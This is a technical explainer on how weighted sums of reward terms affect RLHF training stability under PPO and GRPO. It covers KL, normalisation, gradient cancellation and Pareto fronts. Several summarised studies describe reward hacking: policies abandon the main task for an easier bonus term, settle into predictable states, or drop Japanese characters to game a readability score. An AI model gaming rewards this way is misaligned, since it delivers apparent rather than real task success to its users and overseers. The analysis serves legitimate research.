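# Composite Rewards in RLHF: Weighted Sums of Competing Objectives and Their Effect on Training Stability

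## How a language model is trained on a reward with several terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after its initial training, so that its answers score well on some measure of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. First, engineers train a model that can answer a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

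Quality has several sides, though, and designers often score them separately. They may want a chatbot that does not abuse people, keeps to the question and writes readable sentences. The learning algorithm still needs a single number per response, so they multiply each score by a weight and add:

R = w₁ · (non-toxicity) + w₂ · (relevance) + w₃ · (fluency)

R is a composite reward, and the three scores are its terms. Any rule that turns several scores into one number is a scalarisation. The weighted sum is a linear scalarisation, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are its stated weights. We have to measure whether a model learns less steadily from such a sum than from a single score, and interpreting those measurements requires knowing what the algorithm does with R.

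### From a score to an update

The model being trained is called the policy, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and sampling one token at a time produces a response y. The scoring functions then rate the finished response. The algorithm does not need to differentiate through these functions, so they can be of any kind, such as a toxicity classifier or a rule that checks for a closing bracket.

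What the algorithm needs is the advantage, A, which measures how much better the response scored than expected. The update follows the policy gradient:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the gradient on the right is the direction in which to move them to make y more probable. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage A is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The terms of a composite reward therefore affect the parameters only through A. A polite answer to the wrong question gets a single update that makes it more or less probable, and that update contains no information about which term was responsible.

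To measure whether a response did better than expected, the algorithm subtracts a baseline from its reward. If the baseline does not depend on the response, subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average gradient, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Suppose every response to a prompt scores between 9 and 10. Without a baseline, the algorithm would strongly reinforce all of them, and it would have to average over many samples to detect the small differences that should guide it. According to Lambert, the common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they constrain the update.

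### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a value function, an additional model that learns to predict, at each token, the reward still to come. With a composite reward it has to predict the sum. PPO also reuses each batch of responses for several gradient steps, so the policy soon differs from the older version, π_old, that wrote them. The ratio ρ = π / π_old tracks the difference token by token, and PPO maximises

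min( ρ · A , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds the ratio within a band around 1. Take ε = 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage. Once the token has become 20% more probable than it was under π_old, the expression goes flat and that token contributes no further gradient. For a negative advantage the same happens at 20% less probable. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the gradient stays on and pulls it back.

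Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, keeps the clipped ratio and drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in response i gets the same Aᵢ. Dividing by the standard deviation, known as group normalisation, puts every prompt on a common scale. Lambert notes that when the rewards for a prompt barely differ, the standard deviation is small, so the division magnifies their differences. In the usual version, each reward rᵢ is already a sum of terms before it is normalised. A variant, decoupled normalisation, rescales each term before adding them.

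### Reference KL and step KL

A reward model is reliable only on text of roughly the kind it learned from, so RLHF usually charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. The full objective is

maximise E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and β is the weight on the KL term. This term, called the reference KL, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on text that is unlikely under the frozen copy.

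Step KL is the divergence between the policy just before an update and the policy just after it. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation lists it separately from the KL to the reference policy and warns that the two are not the same. Other sources distinguish them less carefully. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the reference penalty as a trust region, a term that PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), used for a limit on the step. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* says that clipping in GRPO keeps updates from straying too far from "the reference policy", although the ratio in its own formula compares the policy with π_old. A report that "policy KL spiked" can therefore refer to either divergence.

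Reference KL and step KL rise for different reasons. Reference KL measures the policy's distance from the frozen copy, so it can climb over thousands of small updates. When it jumps, the sampled text has probably changed in character. For example, the policy may have begun to repeat a phrase that the frozen copy would almost never produce. Step KL jumps when a single update is too large because of a high learning rate, an outlying advantage or a small, noisy batch. The two can move in opposite directions, since a large update that carries the policy back towards its starting point raises step KL and lowers reference KL.

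PPO's clipping helps limit step KL but does not guarantee that it stays small. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) pointed out that bounding the probability ratio is not enough to bound the divergence, and proposed applying the clip when the KL itself passes a limit. *OR Else* (2026) repeats the point for language models, noting that clipping alone does not impose TRPO's constraint. Clipping zeroes the gradient from a token whose probability has moved far enough, but all tokens share the same parameters, so the gradient from other tokens can move that probability further.

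In many runs, the clip has no effect. If the algorithm takes only one gradient step per batch, the policy and π_old are identical at that step, so the ratio is exactly 1 and there is nothing to clip. Lambert reports that PPO and GRPO often run this way on language models. But DAPO, a relative of GRPO, takes 16 steps per batch. Tülu 3, an open training recipe, took four PPO iterations per batch for its models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one for its model of 405 billion, to keep training stable. In a one-step run, the size of the update depends on the learning rate and any cap on the gradient.

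Where the reference penalty enters also varies. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing the advantage, whereas GRPO adds it to the objective as a separate term. Doubling all three reward weights under PPO therefore halves the penalty relative to the reward. Under GRPO, it also doubles the group's standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same and β has the same effect as before. β may also be very small or absent. A current example configuration from Hugging Face, which adds an accuracy reward to a format reward, sets it to 0.001, and Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models have turned the penalty off. Reference KL can still be measured in a run without the penalty, but nothing in the objective limits it.

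### Three terms that compete

The terms in the running example are measured in quite different ways. Non-toxicity is usually 1 minus a classifier's probability that the text is toxic, so it lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for most ordinary replies. Relevance is commonly the cosine similarity between two embeddings, the vectors a network produces from the prompt and the response. It can range from −1 to 1 but tends to occupy a much narrower band for real text. Fluency is usually the average log-probability per token under a frozen language model, which is at most 0 and has no lower bound. Perplexity, the exponential of the negative of that average, contains the same information, but its minimum is 1 and lower values are better, so it has to be negated or otherwise transformed before it is added to the sum.

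These ranges matter even before training begins. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper and the policy samples four replies. The scores below are invented, and the last two columns show the results of applying GRPO's formula to their weighted sums.

| Reply | Non-toxicity | Relevance | Fluency | Advantage, weights 1, 1, 1 | Advantage, weights 1, 1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
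| Sound advice, politely put | 0.98 | 0.80 | −2.0 | 0.74 | 1.43 |
| "Thank you for your question, I am happy to help." | 0.99 | 0.30 | −1.2 | 0.95 | −0.23 |
| Sound advice with an insult | 0.40 | 0.75 | −2.6 | −0.09 | −1.37 |
| A string of keywords | 0.97 | 0.85 | −5.5 | −1.60 | 0.17 |

With equal weights, the empty pleasantry gets the strongest encouragement of the four and the insult gets almost no penalty. This happens because fluency varies over more than four units, while the other scores vary by about half a unit. A term's influence on the sum depends on its effective weight, which is its stated weight multiplied by its spread. *grpo trainer*, a documentation page for GRPO training, gives equal weights as the default when the user supplies several reward functions and no weights. Cutting w₃ to 0.1 corrects the top of the ranking but slightly encourages the string of keywords.

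The pleasantry is harmless and well formed, but it doesn't answer the question. A reply that engages with the question has to use rarer words and, on some subjects, words that a toxicity classifier penalizes, so raising the relevance score can lower the other two.

The fluency term is also odd because it overlaps with the reference penalty. The policy that maximises the objective is the frozen copy with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward responses.

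π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β )

Since R is a sum, the exponential splits into one factor per term, and each weight matters only through its ratio to β. Suppose the fluency score is the total log-probability of the response under π_ref. Its factor is then π_ref raised to the power w₃/β, and the whole expression contains π_ref to the power 1 + w₃/β. With w₃ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, which is Hugging Face's default for PPO, the power is 3. Leaving aside the other two terms, the optimum triples the original model's differences in log-probability between responses, which favours those the model already found probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that the reference policy already encodes fluency. A fluency term of this sort is therefore partly redundant.

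Because the terms compete, in general no single policy is best on all of them. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every term and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, and these are the defensible compromises. On the front, improving one term means doing worse on at least one other. If all the weights are positive, a policy that maximises the weighted sum is on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. Changing the weights moves the maximum along the front, which is the usual justification for using the weights to choose a compromise.

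A policy can be undominated and still not maximize any weighted sum. Suppose three policies have average non-toxicity and relevance of (0.9, 0.3), (0.55, 0.55) and (0.3, 0.9). None dominates another. If the weights add up to 1, the middle policy always scores 0.55, while at least one of the other two scores 0.6 or more, so no choice of weights makes the middle policy the best. A model that chose between the outer two at random, with equal probability, would average 0.6 on both terms and beat the middle one, but few designers would want a chatbot that used the more toxic policy half the time. These results concern the exact maximum, and a training run of limited length may stop well short of it.

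### What "rough" can mean

People call training rough when a curve on their screen jumps about, and there are several curves to choose from.

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector at each update. A gradient spike is an isolated update whose norm is far above the recent average. The threshold is a matter of convention, but five times the mean of the previous hundred updates would be workable. A spike need not do damage, because trainers commonly shrink any gradient above a cap (Hugging Face's default is 1.0) before applying it. A spike alone also doesn't show that the reward is the cause. walkinglabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary*, a page of course notes, sensibly advises checking the learning-rate schedule first when loss, KL and gradient norm all jump together.

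Another measure is how much the objective changes from one step to the next. This depends on the reward's scale, so it can be misleading when comparing a composite reward with a single score. A sum of three terms may vary more than one term simply because it is a larger number, and its objective will then fluctuate more without the policy behaving any worse. A fair comparison requires putting the rewards on a common scale first.

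Reports need to include both the mean and the peak KL over the run. Another measure is how far a score has fallen from its peak, calculated as its highest value so far minus its current value. When the reward has several terms, each term needs its own curve, because the combined reward R can keep rising while relevance falls. GRPO training logs in Hugging Face's library record each reward function separately.

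Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, give a worked example of such measures. Their method divides a single reward model's score among the sentences of a response, then among the tokens, so it does not test composite rewards. To measure how smooth training was, they trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with PPO on three random seeds and calculated four quantities for an early and a late stretch of training: the mean reference KL, the mean absolute change in the PPO objective between steps, the variance of reward scores within an evaluation batch, and the variance over time of the policy's entropy (a measure of how spread out its choices are). They count lower values as better for all four.

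| Measure | Ordinary RLHF, steps 0–1000 | S2T-RLHF, steps 0–1000 | Ordinary RLHF, steps 5000–6000 | S2T-RLHF, steps 5000–6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reference KL | 0.00405 | 0.00418 | 0.00523 | 0.00837 |
| Step-to-step change of objective | 0.01134 | 0.00101 | 0.01106 | 0.00719 |
| Variance of reward scores | 0.1071 | 0.2477 | 0.2413 | 0.4549 |
| Variance of entropy over time | 3.1156 | 2.8496 | 2.9479 | 2.8489 |

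Chen and colleagues write that the objective's oscillation drops by an order of magnitude. It does in the early window, but in the late window it drops by only about a third. The steadier method also drifts 60% further from the reference model late in training and has roughly twice the variance in reward scores. They argue, reasonably, that the extra drift came with higher reward and no collapse, and that variance in scores is not the same as volatility in updates. Still, the two methods would have ranked the other way round if mean KL had been the measure of instability.

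The uncertainties are also large. The early figure for S2T-RLHF is 0.00101 ± 0.01299, a spread nearly thirteen times the mean. An average of absolute changes cannot be negative, and the standard deviation of three non-negative numbers is at most about 1.7 times their mean. The ± is therefore very unlikely to measure variation among three seeds. Presumably it measures variation from step to step, in which case the table doesn't show whether the seeds agreed.

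The summaries also leave out gradient norm, step KL and peak KL. Peak KL matters because a mean can hide a spike. If reference KL is 0.004 for 999 steps and 1 on a single step, the mean over the thousand steps is only 0.005. Such spikes do occur. Chen and colleagues compared their method with two others that assign credit token by token, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, about three times their usual one. Under one of the others, ABC, which divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights, reference KL began to show large spikes at around step 450. Under both of the others, the training reward swung widely, fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run.

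## What adding terms does to gradients, noise and KL

Adding rewards together does not in itself make an objective rougher. Write Jⱼ for the policy's average score on term j. The composite objective is J = Σ wⱼJⱼ, and because differentiation is linear,

∇J = Σ wⱼ ∇Jⱼ

One measure of roughness is how fast the gradient can change. Let Lⱼ be the smallest number such that moving the parameters a distance d never changes ∇Jⱼ by more than Lⱼ · d. If the weights are non-negative, the triangle inequality implies that the corresponding number for the composite is at most Σ wⱼLⱼ. If the weights also add to one, this bound is a weighted average of the Lⱼ, so the composite is no rougher than its roughest term. It may still be rougher than the term the designer would otherwise have used alone.

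The learning algorithm receives only the total reward. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that combining objectives in a weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, yields an ordinary single-objective problem. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, adds that in theory a weighted sum gains nothing over one reward function, though separate terms are often easier to specify. Any extra instability must come from the scale of the terms, the noise in sampled gradients, the normalisation of advantages or changes in the scores during training.

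### Scale

The deviation of R from its mean is the weighted sum of the deviations of its terms. Squaring that sum and averaging gives

Var(R) = Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼ wₖ Cov(rⱼ, rₖ)

For two terms with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation κ, this becomes

Var(R) = (w₁σ₁)² + (w₂σ₂)² + 2κ · w₁σ₁ · w₂σ₂

The weights and standard deviations appear only as products, wⱼσⱼ, which are the effective weights.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out what this means for GRPO's advantages. Write eⱼ for the effective weight of term j and σ_R for the standard deviation of the sum. In the limit of very large groups, the correlation between a term and the advantage is

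( eⱼ² + the covariances of the weighted term j with the other weighted terms ) / ( eⱼ · σ_R )

When the terms are uncorrelated, this reduces to eⱼ / σ_R. Two uncorrelated terms with effective weights of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the update follows the second almost exclusively. A term's correlation with the advantage can also be negative, even when its weight is positive. For example, if two terms have effective weights of 0.1 and 0.5 and a correlation of −0.4 with each other, the numerator for the weaker term is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so responses that score well on it tend to get lower advantages.

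Unbounded terms make the problem worse. Suppose a designer subtracts perplexity from a non-toxicity score between 0 and 1, with both weights equal to 1. In a group of eight replies, seven have a perplexity of 20 and one garbled reply has 500. Under GRPO, the garbled reply gets an advantage of about −2.47 and the other seven get about 0.35 each. A civil reply and an abusive one among the seven might differ by almost 1 in non-toxicity, but their advantages would differ by only 0.006. (These figures and those below use the sample standard deviation, with n − 1 in the denominator, while the table of replies about the wine stain used n.)

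Reducing the weight on perplexity only partly solves the problem. A weight of 0.002 would lower perplexity's effective weight in this group to 0.34, comparable to that of non-toxicity. But in a group without a garbled reply, where perplexity has a standard deviation of perhaps 4, the same weight gives it an effective weight of 0.008, so fluency hardly counts. Taking the logarithm of perplexity works better because it cuts the gap between perplexities of 20 and 500 from 480 to 3.2.

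*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three terms and four responses. Two of the terms have a correlation of 0.98, and the third is almost unrelated to them. The third has a standard deviation of about 3.8, roughly nine times that of the others, so its variance alone makes up 91% of Var(R).

A term can have a large effective weight and still carry little information. Ichihara and colleagues tested GRPO on a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The problem had 50 options and three reward functions, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Each function's average rose with the same hidden value, so the same option had the highest average under all three. GRPO nevertheless learned the two less noisy functions slowly or not at all, because the noisiest one dominated the sum. Dr. GRPO, a variant that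 subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, had the same problem.

Ichihara and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they trained models to translate English into Japanese. The reward added BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, to a readability score. For Sarashina, a Japanese model, readability varied more than accuracy throughout training. GRPO raised its readability from 0.70 to 0.86, while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's readability rose more, from 0.67 to 0.90, but the model eventually stopped producing Japanese characters, since a text without difficult Japanese words counts as readable. A separate judge model preferred the trained Llama to the original in only 35.6% of comparisons, but it preferred the trained Sarashina in 66%, so an update dominated by one reward term can still improve the translations.

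### Cancellation

Even terms with equal effective weights can pull the parameters in opposing directions. Suppose there are two parameters and two terms, whose exact gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), each of length 1. With weights of one half, the composite gradient is (0.1, 0.3), which has length 0.32. This direction still improves both terms, but the composite gradient is less than a third as long as either term's gradient.

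The algorithm estimates these gradients from sampled responses, so each estimate is noisy. If the noise in the two estimates is independent and equally large, averaging them reduces the noise to 1/√2, or 0.71, of its former size. The signal shrinks more, to 0.32, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to 0.32 / 0.71, or about 0.45 of its value for one term. Recovering the old ratio would take five times as many samples.

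The noises are not in fact independent, because both estimates come from the same responses. For term j the estimate is the average of

Aᵢⱼ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

over the sampled responses yᵢ, where Aᵢⱼ is the advantage of response i on term j. The gradient of log π is the same vector for every term. A response with an unusually long gradient therefore disturbs all the estimates at once, and the direction of each disturbance depends on the sign of the advantage.

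Write cos for the cosine of the angle between the exact gradients (−0.8 here) and κ for the correlation between the noises. With equal weights and equal lengths, adding the second term multiplies the ratio of signal to noise by

√( (1 + cos) / (1 + κ) )

With κ = 0, this gives the 0.45 above, and with κ = 0.5 it gives 0.37. If κ is also −0.8, the noise cancels as much as the signal does, so the ratio does not change. Conflicting gradients therefore reduce precision only to the extent that the noise cancels less than the signal.

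Whether they do depends on the source of the conflict. If the two terms rank the same replies in opposite orders, so that the more relevant reply is always the more toxic one, their advantages have opposite signs and mostly cancel when added, before they multiply any gradient. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) proves the limiting case. If a response's advantages on different terms do not all have the same sign, some set of non-negative weights adding to one makes their sum exactly zero, and with those weights the response contributes neither signal nor noise.

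If toxicity instead varies only on prompts about politics, and relevance only on prompts about cookery, the two noises come from separate samples and are nearly independent, even though the gradients may push the same parameters in opposite directions. The arithmetic for independent noises then applies, and the composite does make learning less precise.

A lower ratio can still produce a smooth curve. Under plain gradient ascent with a fixed learning rate, cancellation shortens the steps, so the run may look smoother while making less progress. Most language models train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. This restores much of the lost step length, but a larger share of each step is noise. The policy therefore drifts more at random, even though its gradient norm has fallen.

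### Normalisation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can have the same effect on a single prompt. Consider four replies with these scores.

| Reply | Non-toxicity | Relevance | Fluency | Sum | GRPO advantage | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.5 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.5 | −0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.5 | −0.0025 |
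| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.5 | −0.0025 |

The replies differ greatly in non-toxicity and relevance, but these differences cancel in the sum, leaving only a difference of 0.01 in fluency, which may be no more than an error in the scoring model. The sums have a mean of 1.0025 and a standard deviation of 0.005. Dividing by 0.005 turns a deviation of 0.0075 into an advantage of 1.5, the largest possible in a group of four. Replies 2 and 4 get the same advantage although one is mostly civil and the other mostly abusive. More generally, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa* that, with the other responses held fixed, GRPO's advantage for a response depends on its scores only through their sum.

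The composite's advantages are the same overall size as those from a single reward. With non-toxicity as the only reward, the four replies would get advantages of 0.98, 0.73, −0.73 and −0.98. The squares of these numbers add up to 3, as do the squares of the composite's advantages, so you could not detect a problem by logging advantage sizes. But the direction of the update now depends on which reply the scoring error happens to fall on. If the policy answers the prompt again and the error falls on a different reply, the update will be just as large and may point in another direction.

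Without the division, the same group would have almost no effect, because its advantages would be 200 times smaller. Cancellation therefore weakens this prompt's update under Dr. GRPO but not under GRPO. Many PPO implementations instead standardise advantages across the whole batch, so the advantages for a prompt with nearly tied rewards stay small relative to those for other prompts, unless most of the batch is nearly tied too.

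GDPO's decoupled normalisation, which standardises each reward separately before summing, does not fix the problem in this example. The standardised scores for non-toxicity and relevance are opposites and still cancel, while the fluency scores become 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the sum is the same as before. GDPO then rescales across the batch, which may moderate the result, but standardisation has already enlarged the 0.01 difference in fluency to 2.

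Two recent papers disagree about whether the shrinking denominator is a defect. If two terms each have an effective weight of 0.3, the standard deviation of their sum is 0.42 when they are uncorrelated and 0.095 when their correlation is −0.95. The same difference in total reward therefore produces an advantage 4.5 times as large in the second case. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, call this a cause of instability because it amplifies noise, and credit the observation to the GDPO paper. Hu and colleagues consider the adjustment useful because it adapts the strength of the update to how the terms are related. Their only objection is that terms with large scales dominate it. Both views can be right, depending on how reliable the remaining differences in total reward are.

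*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes that condition explicit. It treats each score as a true value plus noise and shows that normalisation magnifies the noise when the true values in a group are close together. In its experiments, removing the division helped with dense, noisy scores from a reward model but made little difference with exact right-or-wrong scores in maths. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same effect in image generation and calls it an "illusory advantage". Both analyses concern single scores, but composites can also produce near-ties when differences in their terms cancel out.

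They also allow a minor term to take over when the main term is constant within a group. Suppose an agent earns 10 for completing a task and a small bonus, with weight λ, for some intermediate behaviour s. If every attempt in a group fails, the rewards differ only in λs. Leaving aside the small constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage is

λ(sᵢ − mean of s) / (λ · standard deviation of s) = (sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

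The weight has disappeared. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes no difference in such a group.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this prediction on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. The bonus rewarded the agent for improving its prediction of what it would observe next. At weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and every run finished with a success rate of 1% or less. Advantages this large were possible because the software normalised over every step of all four attempts together, up to 200 samples. The agents had learned to reach situations they could predict perfectly and stay there. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of training without the bonus.

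Amplification does not fully explain the collapse. The runs without the bonus had a similarly small penalty for invalid actions, which GRPO could magnify in the same way, yet none of them collapsed. Wang concludes that a term is dangerous only if its values keep varying within groups and the policy can exploit it, and that even then collapse does not always follow. The work is a single-author preprint, but it covers 74 preregistered experimental arms and tests the mechanism fairly directly by removing one operation.

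Composite rewards can also disable a safeguard in DAPO, which discards groups whose responses all score the same and samples new ones, because such groups contain nothing to learn from. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) examines a filter that checks the composite score instead of correctness. Four wrong answers of different lengths then receive different scores, so the filter keeps them, and normalisation scales the differences due to length into a full-sized update.

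### Change over time

The effective weights can change during a run even if the stated weights stay fixed. A term that equals 1 for success and 0 for failure has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time, 0.22 at 95% and 0.10 at 99%. As the success rate on an easy term approaches 100%, that term has less influence on a plain weighted sum, and the update depends more on the terms that still vary.

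In GRPO, the balance between reward terms can shift abruptly for an individual prompt. *PAPO* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B trained on correctness alone, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, because in more groups the answers were all right or all wrong. If the reward had also contained a small style term, that term would have determined the entire advantage in those groups. The overall balance would therefore have shifted towards style as training progressed, even with fixed weights.

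Decoupled normalisation largely prevents an easy term's influence from fading. It scores each response relative to its group, so a single failure among eight gets −2.47 whether failures are common or rare across the batch. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, object that a nearly mastered term can then keep considerable influence as long as its scores vary within groups. They multiply each term's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the fraction of its possible range that the batch average has reached and γ controls the strength of the correction. With γ = 1, a term at 95% of its maximum keeps a twentieth of its weight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum may not be achievable. A relevance score that never exceeds 0.85 in practice, for example, would keep some of its weight even when it could improve no further.

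Training can change direction even without noise. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with three possible actions and two equally weighted rewards, one for the main task and one for an easier goal such as brevity. The table gives the average rewards, calculated from the parameters of the case plotted in the paper.

| Action | Initial probability | Main task | Easier goal | Sum |
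|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does neither | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pursues the easier goal | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Pursues the main task | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

The policy gradient changes each action's preference in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Both useful actions have rewards above the starting average of 0.51, but the policy chooses the main task nine times as often as the easier goal, so its preference for the main task grows more than seven times as fast. Once the policy has almost stopped choosing the useless action, the average is about 1.01 and the main task's reward no longer exceeds it. The easier goal's reward is still about 0.09 above the average, so the policy gradually shifts towards that goal. Success on the main task climbs towards 0.91 and then falls to 0.10.

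Li and colleagues find this reversal with the exact policy gradient and with the average dynamics of GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The composite reward R improves throughout because the policy is moving towards the action with the highest sum, so a plot of R alone would look like a smooth, successful run. In this small model, setting the weight on the easier goal below 0.9 fixes the problem by making the main task the better choice. In their experiments with language models, lowering that weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

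PPO has a further difficulty in such a transition because its value function learns from past responses. Suppose relevance has risen by 0.2 since the value function last fitted the data well, while replies to a given prompt differ by only 0.1. All of them now score better than predicted, so PPO reinforces even the worst. As the earlier argument about baselines showed, an error that is the same for every response does not bias the average gradient, but it does add noise. Any improving reward, even a single one, can rise faster than the value function adjusts. With a composite, the value function must track several quantities that change at different speeds, and the errors may add up or cancel. This is a prediction from how PPO works, and confirming it would require logs of value error under matched rewards. GRPO avoids the lag by computing a fresh baseline from each group.

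### The distance from the reference model

A composite can also change how far the policy moves from its starting point. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, set out the usual KL-penalised objective for a weighted sum, and its optimum is the policy π* given earlier. To check this for a given prompt, write that policy in full as

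π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives R = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first part does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

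Since the weights matter only relative to β, multiplying them all by c is the same as dividing β by c. Three terms that agree, each with weight 1, therefore act like one of them with a third of the KL penalty.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and β = 0.5. If one answer's reward is higher by Δ, the optimal policy's odds of choosing it over the other are exp(Δ/β) = exp(2Δ) to 1.

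| Reward | Gap between the answers | Probability of the better answer | Reference KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term | 1 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Three agreeing terms, each with weight 1 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.68 |
| Three agreeing terms, each with weight ⅓ | 1 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Terms that cancel | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

KL is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. With two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, the maximum KL is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, so three agreeing terms move the policy almost as far as it can go.

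For small rewards there is a direct link to the variance of the sum. The reference KL of the optimal policy is approximately

Var(R) / (2β²)

with the variance taken over the reference model's responses. A gap of 0.2 in the example gives a variance of 0.01 and a predicted KL of 0.020, and the exact value is 0.0196. (At a gap of 1 the approximation gives 0.5, which is already well above the true 0.33.) The covariances thus affect KL as well as the gradient. Two uncorrelated terms with equal effective weights lead to roughly twice the KL of either one alone. If the terms are perfectly correlated, KL is four times as high, and if they are strongly opposed it falls towards zero.

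If KL rises after two terms are added to a reward and β is left unchanged, this does not show that composites are unstable, because the added terms may only have weakened the penalty relative to the reward. A fair comparison matches both β and the spread of the total reward on the reference model's responses. Alternatively, researchers can adjust β until both runs reach the same average KL and then compare their spikes. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) requires the weights to add to one, which helps but does not guarantee a match, since the terms may still have different spreads. GRPO's normalisation largely removes the overall scale, as described earlier, so matching β and how often groups are nearly tied matters more for GRPO.

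The formula for π* describes the policy at the end of training but doesn't bound step KL. A policy can reach π* smoothly or through a series of large jumps.

### Which compromises a weighted sum can reach

Researchers disagree about whether a weighted sum can reach every compromise on the Pareto front. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that fixed weights "provably" fail when the front is not convex. In their geometric argument, each set of weights defines a family of parallel lines (planes, with three terms) on which the weighted sum is constant. Maximising the sum means moving outwards to the last line that touches the set of achievable scores. That line never touches a point in a dent in the front, whatever the weights.

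The argument that a weighted sum can miss points on the front is sound, but it requires the front to have a dent, and there is no dent if a policy may be any probability distribution over responses. Take two policies, and for each prompt use the first with probability α and the second otherwise. The mixture's average score on each term is α times the first policy's score plus 1 − α times the second's. Every point on the line between two achievable points is therefore achievable, so the set of achievable scores is convex. *Panacea* (2024) proves on this assumption that weighted sums recover the whole front for a language model. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves the corresponding result for reinforcement learning in general, and shows that the weighted sum can miss points if policies have to be deterministic.

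A limit on KL from the reference policy doesn't create a dent in the Pareto front either. KL is a convex function of the policy, so a mixture of two policies that satisfy the limit also satisfies it.

Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is especially serious for language models because the relation between parameters and scores is highly non-linear. But a non-linear function can still have a convex set of outputs. The front could have a dent if the network cannot represent the necessary mixtures. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) studied this problem in supervised learning with several tasks sharing one network. If the network is wide enough, it can do every task as well as possible, and the front shrinks to a single point. If it is too narrow, the tasks compete for capacity, and a weighted sum can trace the whole front only under certain conditions. A large language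 model has plenty of capacity for choosing between two styles of reply, but a small adapter trained for a few hundred steps may not. The convexity proofs also concern exact maxima, which gradient training may fail to find.

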